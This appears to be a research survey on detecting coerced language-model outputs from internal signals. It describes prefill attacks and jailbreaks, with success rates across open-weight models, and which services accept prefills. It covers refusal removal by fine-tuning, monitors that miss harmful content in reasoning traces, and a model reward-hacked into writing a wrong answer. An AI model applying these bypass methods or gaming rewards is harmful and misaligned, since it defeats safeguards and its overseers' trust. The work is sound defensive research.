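# Detecting coerced outputs from internal conflict signals in language models

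## What counts as a coerced output and as an internal conflict

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to answer in certain ways and to refuse certain requests, but an outsider can often push a model to write text it otherwise wouldn't. Researchers have begun to ask whether this pressure produces a mismatch between the text and either the model's internal computations or its later answers about its own reply. If the mismatch is regular enough, software could detect it and flag the output.

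A coerced output need not involve anything harmful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 picks indie games over blockbuster games however the user words the question. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took this question from a set of everyday either-or preferences and wrote roughly the first two dozen words of the model's answer themselves, praising blockbusters and breaking off in mid-sentence. The model finished the praise, then wrote that its own perspective leaned toward indie games, which take more creative risks. Any reader can see this reversal. A detector would have to work on the text before it, which favours blockbusters, and only the model's internals could show there that its usual answer is different.

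### Where one can look inside a model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens so far, picks one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Text that the user typed, text that the model generated and text that someone else inserted into the model's reply all reach the next step in the same form. Formatting markers show whose turn it is, but anyone who can insert text into the model's turn can place it where the markers label it as the model's. Researchers call text on-policy if the model generated it and off-policy if it came from any other source.

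Between the input and the prediction lie the layers, 80 of them in a large open model such as Llama-3.1-70B. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. In the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use for their survey of the field, and leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ computes

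h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small network within the layer) processes the result. The vector h at a given layer and position is called an activation. Attention in these models cannot use information from later positions, so later text cannot change the activations at the last token of the user's request.

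Much of the work on activations assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If so, the projection of h onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to h should shift the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues review the evidence for this assumption and a fair number of counterexamples, and treat the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings.

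A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. In the usual linear form it computes

score = w·h + b,

where researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, for example, trained probes of this kind to spot when a model was calling a software tool incorrectly, passing the score through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They are separate networks that learn a very large stock of directions, such that a sum of only a few of them approximately rebuilds any given activation. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it after the passages that activate it most strongly. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

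Papers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone deploying the detector must also choose a threshold and consider the false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases it wrongly flags. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly at a threshold that keeps this rate low. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor on a benchmark where planted instructions try to hijack a tool-using model. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one hijacking attempt had succeeded. AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative cases, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If those outscore the real attacks, the detector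 misses the attacks. Repeated use also raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false positive rate on each of ten independent occasions, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Coercion as a difference between two runs

A coerced output is text that a model produces under an outside push and would not produce from the same request without that push. The definition compares a run with the push to a run without it, and usually only one of the two took place. Because models choose tokens partly at random and seldom write the same paragraph twice, the comparison has to be between kinds of answer. For example, if A is the set of replies that favour blockbusters, an inserted opening coerces the model towards A to the extent that P(A | request, push) exceeds P(A | request). Coercion in this sense comes in degrees, and an experimenter can measure it well only where the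 model's ordinary behaviour is stable. For this reason, Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered the same way in all seven rephrasings.

Whether an output is coerced does not depend on whether it is harmful. A model that gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks is unsafe but not coerced. Inserting text that the model did not write is not enough to make an output coerced either. Wang and colleagues also inserted openings that argued for the choice the model would have made anyway. Such text is off-policy, but it does not push the model toward a different answer.

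Researchers have studied four ways of pushing a model toward an output. A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues as if it were its own. The request itself doesn't change, so the experimenter can easily make a comparison run by deleting the inserted text and generating again. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request that it was trained to refuse. The comparison is less exact here because the disguise is part of the input, and the experimenter has to decide what the plain request would have been.

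An outsider with access to the model's internals can alter its activations without changing the text. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates, and ablation removes a component or direction. For both methods, the comparison run uses the same prompt on the unmodified model.

The last kind of push comes from training. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24, but for which training mistakenly gave a higher reward to 48. The model repeatedly worked out 24 and then wrote 48. The push was in the model's weights, and nobody had tampered with the conversation. A proper comparison would need the same model trained without the faulty reward. Without that comparison, we have to rely on the model's own arithmetic, which is weaker evidence but hard to dismiss in this case.

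### Candidate signs of conflict

A conflict signal is a measurable internal or reported sign that the model's own tendency differs from the text it is producing. The most studied candidate is a representation of harm that persists while the model complies. *HARC* (2026) defines a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction (one whose removal suppresses refusal) and treats them as separable. It reports that the well-known jailbreak DAN suppresses the refusal signal on the prompt but leaves the harmfulness signal intact, so the model's activations still represent the request as harmful even as it starts to answer.

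Another candidate is a mismatch between planned and actual content. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, the subject of a model's response is often fixed before the first word. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a model open-ended requests, such as to think of a food, fifty times each. Its choices varied far less than those of the same model before post-training. If the activations over the request already encode a plan, an inserted opening on a different subject contradicts that plan, and one can in principle read the plan from the activations.

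The same authors also measured entropy, which expresses how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are:

H = −Σ p log p,

in nats. A certain prediction has entropy 0, and two equally likely tokens give about 0.69. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text, so a rise in entropy within a reply could betray words that the model did not choose. It could equally betray a hard question.

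One can also ask the model, after its reply, whether it meant what it wrote. The model might answer merely by rereading the text and judging whether it looks odd. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by forcing an unlikely word into a reply and then adding the matching concept to the model's activations from before that word. The model then said it had intended the word. Its answer therefore depended at least partly on earlier internal states, so someone who can alter those states can also alter the answer. Self-report and entropy may also disagree, since G. and Lindsey traced them to different mechanisms within one model.

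Finally, some features are tied to error or distress. In the episodes where Claude Opus 4.6 alternated between 24 and 48, Anthropic found active features it labelled as panic and anxiety, frustration, and embarrassed acknowledgement of mistakes. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, which is evidence against reading it as a sign of coercion specifically.

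Labels like these can suggest more than the measurements support. "Conflict" is used here in a functional sense, to mean that some part of the computation favours one output while the model produces another. It implies nothing about experience. In an interview before release, Claude Opus 4.6 described the struggle over the wrong answer as a candidate for genuinely bad experience, if it has experience at all. Because the model learned from human writing, that remark cannot settle whether it does.

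### Three tests for a conflict signal

All of these candidates correlate with coercion in some experiment. Three tests help to establish what a given signal is responding to.

The content test checks whether the signal also fires on harmful text that the model was not pushed into writing. If it does, the signal tracks harm, and it detects jailbreaks because they ask for harmful things. The test is often hard to run because a well-trained model rarely writes such text. Wang and colleagues inserted badly misaligned behaviour into transcripts and asked models whether the earlier turns were theirs. They could not obtain similar transcripts that the models had written themselves, so they could not say how often a model would disown its own misconduct. A signal may also fail to track harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious input had largely learned instruction-like phrasing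 and trigger words, and they kept flagging prompts after the researchers removed the harmful content.

The harmless-coercion test checks whether the signal fires when the forced text is innocuous. The game question is one such case, and G. and Lindsey devised a well-controlled one. They took the opening words of the model's own answer to a request to describe haggis and placed them after two requests, the original one and a request to think of a food. The words override whatever food the model was going to choose only after the open request, and the entropy of the rest of the reply was higher there. The same held for all eight subjects they tried, from sport to philosophers. Harmful content can't explain the difference, because the forced words are identical in both conditions.

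The causal test is whether changing the signal changes behaviour. A probe can succeed by reading information that later layers never use, or that only accompanies the property in its training examples. One way to check is to erase what the probe reads, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged output proves little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Another way is to add the direction and look for the opposite effect. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied a mild conflict in which the operator's standing instructions demand one thing and the user another. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear readout of the activations identified which side won with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, against 0.80 for a baseline given only descriptive data about each trial. Adding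 one direction, averaged from probes fitted to four separate conflicts, raised obedience to the operator from 13% to 53%. Directions chosen mainly because they separated the pooled outcomes well were poor at steering the model, so high probe accuracy can't replace an intervention.

A detector can fail the content test and the harmless-coercion test and still be useful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe for harmfulness on the activations at the last token of the request. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%, and the probe flagged every one of those requests with no false positives on everyday instructions. The prefilled words come after the last token of the request, so the probe's input is identical with and without the attack. The probe therefore cannot detect the coercion itself. It responds just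 as strongly to a harmful request that nobody has tampered with, and it would find nothing to flag in a forced opinion about video games. This may not matter to an operator who wants to stop dangerous answers. For that purpose, the probe's main weaknesses are that it wrongly flagged 12% of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, and that its average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on unsafe requests worded differently from those in its training data.

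## Prefill attacks: replies whose first words someone else wrote

The prefill that all but ended refusals in Kwon's experiment altered neither the request nor the model. It altered only the point from which the model began to write. To see why that matters so much, write x for the request and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the reply. Ordinarily the model draws each token in turn:

yₜ ~ P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

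Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe a prefill as overriding the first steps of this process. Someone fixes the first k tokens as ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, and the model takes over with

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ).

Both lines use the same function P and differ only in the text after the bar, but the model's predictions can depend heavily on that text.

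Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens with a refusal in 98% of runs when it receives a harmful request, and starts to comply in the other 2%. After nine tokens of a compliant answer, it has only a 4% chance of starting a refusal at token 10, and it never refuses later. The model then gives a harmful answer in 0.02 × 0.96 of runs, or about 1.9%. If someone else supplies the nine tokens, the rate is 96%. A developer who tests the model with plain requests will measure the first rate, not the second. Further safety training might cut the share of runs that start to comply from 2% to 0.02%, which would make the rate on plain requests a hundred times lower but leave the rate with supplied tokens at 96%.

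The tendency to refuse still shows in the model's predictions at the forced positions, which the model computes but the software doesn't use. At the first position, they favour a refusal by 0.98. Whoever runs the model can use these predictions to measure how unlikely the inserted words were. But an unlikely opening is weak evidence of coercion, because a programmer who starts every reply with a bracket to get output in a certain format also inserts something the model would seldom have written.

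### Safety training a few tokens deep

Real models resemble the invented one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) argues that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its reply, a pattern it calls shallow safety alignment.

Their first experiment used base models, which have had no safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its replies with a short refusal phrase such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For base Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. These models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by teaching a model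 to produce only the first few words of a refusal, since the model already tends to continue one.

To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo. They ran the same text through a base model and its safety-trained counterpart, and at each position compared the two sets of predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

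D = Σ p_aligned log(p_aligned / p_base),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. D is zero if the two models predict the same thing. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair it was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Several words into a harmful answer, then, the safety-trained model was predicting much the same continuation as a model with no safety training at all. Anyone hoping to detect a prefill from late output probabilities would have had little to work with in these models.

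The success of prefill attacks is consistent with this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when its first five tokens were prefilled, and in 57.0% when the first forty were. Qi and colleagues traced the weakness to the training data. People who write example answers for training do not write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. A model that learns from ratings of its own replies rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

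The researchers then trained the model on the missing examples. Half of the safety examples began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal, and the rest began with the refusal. The set contained only 256 harmful requests, and the researchers added ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers to keep the model useful. The attack success rate for prefills of 5 to 40 tokens fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. Divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as expected if the explanation is right, and the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence for the explanation than the divergence curves alone. However, the researchers tested only one small model, on the kind of attack they had trained it to resist.

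Later work accepts this diagnosis but revises the explanation and the remedy. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked why training on whole refusals should affect mostly their first words. Part of the answer is that training pushes less on tokens the model already predicts well. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, and the slope of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for the token is −(1 − p). The slope has a magnitude of 0.9 at p = 0.1, but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of the rest, so the opening words receive most of the correction.

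Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where p approaches 1 after the opening. When they measured p on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it rose sharply and then levelled off, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At p = 0.5 the push still has half its full strength. The argument can therefore explain why training changes the model's predictions less at later tokens than at early ones, but it does not show that the change at later tokens should be close to zero.

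Their account also predicts that the start of the reply is not special, and the evidence for this is stronger. They placed a short stretch of harmful text partway through a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then produced harmful content in more than 75% of cases. Recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed only partly helped. With 25 to 100 inserted tokens, a model with that training failed in 3.8% to 20.9% of cases when the harmful text came first, and in 18.4% to 34.3% when it came in the middle of a refusal. Training on insertions at random positions lowered the mid-refusal failure rate to between 2.7% and 5.9%, and left the rate for harmful text at the start about the same. A detector that checks only the opening of a reply would therefore miss some forced text.

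Other remedies have had mixed success. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method on three models. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100, and the models resisted prefills better. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a defence designed for jailbreaks in the prompt. The defence cut the average success rate of prefill attacks across five models and several prefill lengths from 49.6% to 21.7%, but prefills still worked more than 83% of the time on Llama3-8B.

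*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the safety decision out of the reply. The model writes an assessment, commits to a decision, and then answers. The changes made by training now spread over the assessment and peak near the decision. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became more or less safe to match, which is good evidence that the decision has some effect on the reply's safety. An attacker who can write into the assessment therefore has a new target, although training also made the reply after the decision more resistant.

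A model whose behaviour is shallow can still represent harm internally, even as its predictions drift back towards those of a base model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the formatting tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, reinserted them partway through a reply, and examined the activations there. A linear probe could tell harmful replies from harmless ones more easily when the tokens were inserted deeper into the reply. The activations at the last word of the reply gave a much weaker signal. Like Kwon's probe, this one detects harmful content, not whether the text was forced.

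### Success rates on open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, ran the largest test of prefilling on open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. The test covered 23 strategies and 50 models from six providers. Its main benchmark has 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each strategy had five variants, giving 115 prefills per request. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. An answer counted as a success only if two judge models both rated it as strongly helpful to the harmful purpose.

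For nearly all models, at least one of the 115 prefills worked on almost every request. Among the six large recent models, Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest success rate, at 75%. An attacker using only the best strategy, with its five variants, succeeded on 74% of requests against GLM-4.7 and on over 90% against Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

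These rates do not all measure coercion. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers repeated them without a prefill. It might therefore have written much of its text after a prefill anyway, and under the definition used here such text is only weakly coerced, if at all. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more reliably without a prefill, so their harmful answers after a prefill are more useful for studying conflict.

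The wording of the prefill made a large difference. Averaged over the six large models, a generic expression of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and the most effective strategy succeeded on 73.7%. A developer who tests a model against only one stock phrase may wrongly conclude that it is robust.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before their final answer, failed differently. When Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically produced the harmful content there, and often then refused in the final answer. The researchers still counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful content was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. A monitor that read only the final answer would see the refusal but miss the forced content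 in the reasoning.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did better. With a prefill in its reasoning, it complied with 25% of the requests, and it usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. But when the attack bypassed the reasoning stage, at least one prefill worked on 99% or more of the requests. Most strategies that bypassed reasoning also lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 10 to 54 points from 96.2%. A prefill tailored to the model succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the score by only 4.8 points. Tailoring also raised the success rate against Qwen3-Next Thinking to 54.8%, 22.4 points above the best general strategy. Results from general prefills therefore overestimate how well reasoning models would resist an attacker who had studied them.

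Automated judges produced all of these figures, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct. The requests were fairly general and needed little reasoning, so the results may not hold for difficult technical problems.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, found similar unevenness with far less effort. They tried three simple prefills on each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. It succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. Without an attack, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests. Qwen refused the most, but was also the easiest to break with a prefill. As in the invented example, you can't tell much about what a model will do at the tenth token from how often it refuses at the first. Gemma often began to continue the prefill and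 then refused, sometimes in mid-answer, even when this made the reply incoherent.

The 99% figure comes from only 100 requests, a single judge model and the best of three attempts. The standard prefill alone succeeded on 61% of requests against Qwen. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none had a defence designed for prefills.

### Who can insert a prefill

Anyone who runs an open-weights model controls all the text it reads, including the part marked as the model's own turn. Users of a closed model can do only what the provider's API permits.

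Anthropic long offered prefilling as a convenience, and its documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing data formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play. The company has since withdrawn it from newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if the last message in a request is a partly written reply, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models still accept one. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the same error for that model and for Fable 5. Anthropic advises developers who want a fixed format to use a dedicated setting for structured output. It advises those who want the model to finish an interrupted reply to quote the reply in the user's message, where it is no longer formatted as the model's own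 turn.

OpenAI declined to offer prefilling on safety grounds. In the developer-forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, someone replying on the company's behalf called prefilling very useful for prompt design but so effective that it gets around some of the safety training. Ted Sanders of OpenAI urged Anthropic to disable it too, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One commenter, apparently from Anthropic, defended keeping the feature at that time because the company's Constitutional Classifiers seemed robust to prefills. These classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, so they do not depend on the main model refusing.

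The same model may be available through several services with different rules on prefilling. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested several services and hosting programs in 2026. Amazon's Bedrock rejected prefills, while Google's Vertex AI accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Common programs for hosting open models accepted them by default. Microsoft's Azure accepted a final assistant message for GPT-4o, though OpenAI's own interface does not offer prefilling. A service may accept the message without the model continuing it. In one of Do's printed examples, GPT-4o starts afresh instead of completing the inserted text, which may be one reason only 1.4% of the attempts on it succeeded.

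When a provider blocks prefills, there are no prefilled replies to detect, because the server checks the label on the last message and rejects the request before the model computes anything. This check requires no threshold or estimate of what the model would have preferred. Developers who used prefills for harmless purposes lose the feature. Because the rule covers only the last message, callers can still supply earlier turns that the model never wrote. Wang and colleagues study whether models notice such tampering.

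Open-weight models have no such gate. A company that hosts one for customers can add a gate, or it can allow prefilling for its legitimate uses and run a detector on its own servers, where customers can't reach it. That detector would have to let through the many prefills that only set a format. Someone who runs the model at home can delete a detector as easily as a gate, which leaves only the resistance trained into the weights, and this can also be removed. Qi and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% with six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples. Struppek and colleagues tested models whose refusals other developers had removed by editing the weights. These models answered between 78% and 98% of the harmful requests without a prefill.

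## How the pull to continue a sentence competes with refusal

Prefills work because a model that has begun an answer tends to continue it. Their success rates show how strong this tendency is, but not what happens to the tendency to refuse. The model may have stopped computing anything that favours refusal, or it may still compute it while something stronger outweighs it. A detector can find a conflict only in the second case.

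One early explanation of jailbreaks assumes the second case. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) credits Wei and colleagues with proposing that some jailbreaks make a model's safety objective conflict with its objectives of following instructions and producing fluent text. Researchers have since looked for the opposing parts inside models.

### What an attribution graph shows

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Its main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that led a model to write a particular token after a particular prompt, with a number for how much each feature contributed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method.

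Single neurons in a model's MLP layers usually respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute for these layers that is easier to interpret, called a cross-layer transcoder. It uses features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. Where the substitute's output differs from that of the real layers, the researchers add the difference back as an "error node", which they cannot interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the real run and hold them fixed. These patterns determine how much each position draws on each earlier one.

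The features then act on one another in a simple way. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) the strength of the connection. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the target becomes active if this sum passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "making a bomb" feature receives 2 from features for bombs and 3 from features for making things, and that its threshold is 4. It will be active only where both inputs arrive together.

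Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth, and group the remaining features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, they change the same features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

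### A jailbreak that works for one sentence

When asked directly how to make a bomb, Haiku refuses from the first word. In the graph for that refusal, features for bombs and for making things activate "making a bomb" features. These activate features for dangerous requests, and then a general group of features for harmful requests and refusals. That group promotes the word "I", which is how Haiku's refusals usually begin.

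The jailbreak made the same request but hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle. Haiku wrote the solution, gave one sentence of general instructions, and then refused to go into detail. The graph for the first word suggests that the model had not represented the request as harmful when it began to comply. Several operations ran in parallel, each taking one piece of the puzzle and promoting one piece of the answer. Nothing combined the results into the concept of a bomb, so the model could produce the word without representing its meaning. This fits the model's output probabilities, which gave it about a 10% chance of misspelling the end of the word.

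After Haiku wrote "bomb", features for bombs became active, but it still did not refuse. Lindsey and colleagues found only two plausible harm features at that position, at about 30% and 10% of their strength in the direct request. They hypothesized that the model had not connected "bomb" in its reply with "tell me how to make" in the user's message. To test this, they switched on a "making a bomb" feature at that position, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse at once. Switching on more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most.

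Haiku then began its instructions by restating the task, which put "make" and "bomb" side by side in its own text. The "making a bomb" features rose to roughly 80% of their strength in the direct request. From then on, the activations represented a dangerous request while the model complied with it, which is a conflict in the sense used here. The chance of starting a refusal immediately was about 5%. One word into the instructions, the model still avoided giving specifics in about 30% of its possible continuations. Once it had named a first ingredient, almost every likely continuation continued the list until the end of the sentence or clause. The refusal came at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However".

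In the graph for "However", harmful-request features combined with features that mark the start of a new sentence. Another group of refusal features made "However" less likely and promoted "I", the opening of a flat refusal. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and froze the attention patterns, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly, but when they let the patterns change, it kept complying. The sentence boundary therefore seems to help the refusal start by changing what the model attends to, an effect the graph leaves out.

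This experiment removed the opportunity to refuse but left the grammatical pressure in mid-sentence intact. Testing that pressure would have meant weakening the syntax features there and checking whether the refusal came sooner. The evidence for the pressure is the pattern of output probabilities and one further test, in which the researchers altered the prompt so that the reply would have no sentence breaks, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, states more firmly that features promoting grammar and self-consistency kept the model going until the sentence was complete.

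The same pull can prolong a refusal. The April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a prompt that disguised the word "bomb" more crudely, which Haiku refused more often than the plain request. The graph contained no feature specific to making bombs, which suggested that the verb in the request hardly mattered. When the researchers changed the question to how to detect a bomb, Haiku still refused, and described the harmless question as a request for help in creating explosives. According to a graph for the word "creating", the reply had already begun as a refusal, so the model supplied an activity that it would refuse. When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with "bomb detection" instead. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that even base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. The pull toward consistency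 is therefore not itself a sign of harm or coercion.

### Attention heads on either side

The Haiku graphs take attention as given. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied attention directly in two open models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An attention layer has many heads that work in parallel. Each head draws on its own pattern of earlier positions and adds its own vector to the residual stream.

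The study compared two prompts that contained the same harmful request and the same short phrase inviting the model to continue. In the clean version, the phrase was part of the user's turn, and the models usually refused. In the jailbreak version, the phrase came after that turn, much like a very short prefill, and the models complied substantially more often.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on both prompts, then repeated one run with a single head's output replaced by its output from the other. Any change in the predictions must then come from that head. They scored each head by

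Δ = D(P_clean ‖ P_jailbreak) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and took a high score to mean that the swap moved the model back towards refusing. That reading makes sense if a head's clean output goes into the jailbreak run. The paper describes the opposite swap, under which a head with no influence at all would receive the highest score, because the patched run would be identical to the clean one. Most heads in fact produced only small changes, which fits the first version, so the description is probably a slip.

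In LLaMA, a few heads stood out, particularly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. Deng and colleagues set the output of each leading head to zero during the jailbreak. If the attack then succeeded more often, they called it a safety head, and if less often, a continuation head. Next they used activation scaling, which multiplies a head's output h by a constant:

h′ = w × h.

A value of 0 removes the head, and 1 leaves it unchanged. At w = 5, the attack success rates for LLaMA were as follows.

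| Benchmark | Unchanged | 1 safety head | 3 safety heads | 1 continuation head | 3 continuation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 53.9% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 41.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% |

These are large effects for so few heads, but some of the opposition follows from the method, since the researchers had sorted the heads by whether removing them raised or lowered attack success. The measurement also doesn't fully support the labels, because attack success can't show whether a "continuation head" helps the model continue any text or only helps it comply with requests of this kind.

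Safety heads had different functions in the two models. The researchers reversed the usual link between harm and refusal by asking the models to give an accepting answer to harmful requests and a refusing answer to harmless ones. LLaMA identified 89.0% of harmful requests, but only 51.5% with its safety heads removed, so these heads contribute to recognising harm. Qwen still scored 97.1% with its safety heads removed, but amplifying them fivefold cut its score to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused even where the task called for acceptance. A detector that read these heads would measure something closer to recognition of harm in LLaMA and to refusal in Qwen.

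As a defence, Deng and colleagues ran each model three times per token: unchanged, with amplified safety heads, and with amplified continuation heads. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two amplified runs' scores to the unchanged run's scores. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell from 26% to 11% for LLaMA and from 36% to 9% for Qwen. Using randomly chosen heads lowered it only to 24% and 30%, which is good evidence that the selected heads matter. The defence also lowered Qwen's score on an instruction-following test from 72.5 to 61.6, but the researchers recovered most of that loss by training a copy of the model to imitate the steered one.

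Both models are small, and the study covers one family of attack. The researchers also stopped every reply after 32 tokens, so a model that complied for a sentence and then refused, as Haiku did, might have been cut off before it refused.

Later work on Haiku traced a competition within individual attention heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to cover how heads compute attention scores, which the jailbreak study's graphs left out. A head computes each score from the activations at two positions, and the score determines how much one position draws on the other. The method splits this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

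Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* applied this idea to 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user stated a harmful purpose. In about 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option. In the attention heads that normally fetch the right option, one pair of features increased attention to it, while another pair, linking signs of harm to a refusal feature, reduced it. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. The safety response overrode the ordinary answer, the reverse of a jailbreak, but the model was again writing one thing while a feature indicated another.

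### Why a mechanism is not yet a detector

These experiments are the most direct evidence so far that a single forward pass (the computation that produces the probabilities for one next token) can contain computations favouring opposite outputs. They also pass the causal test, at least in part, because changing the features or heads changed what the models wrote.

But the Haiku jailbreak is a single prompt, chosen because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. In the cruder puzzle, error nodes hid the reason for the refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default, which makes it hard to use them to explain why a refusal failed to start. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence in the graph correlated at 0.72 with how much removing it affected other features.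 The substitute model's response to such changes drifted further from the real model's with each layer.

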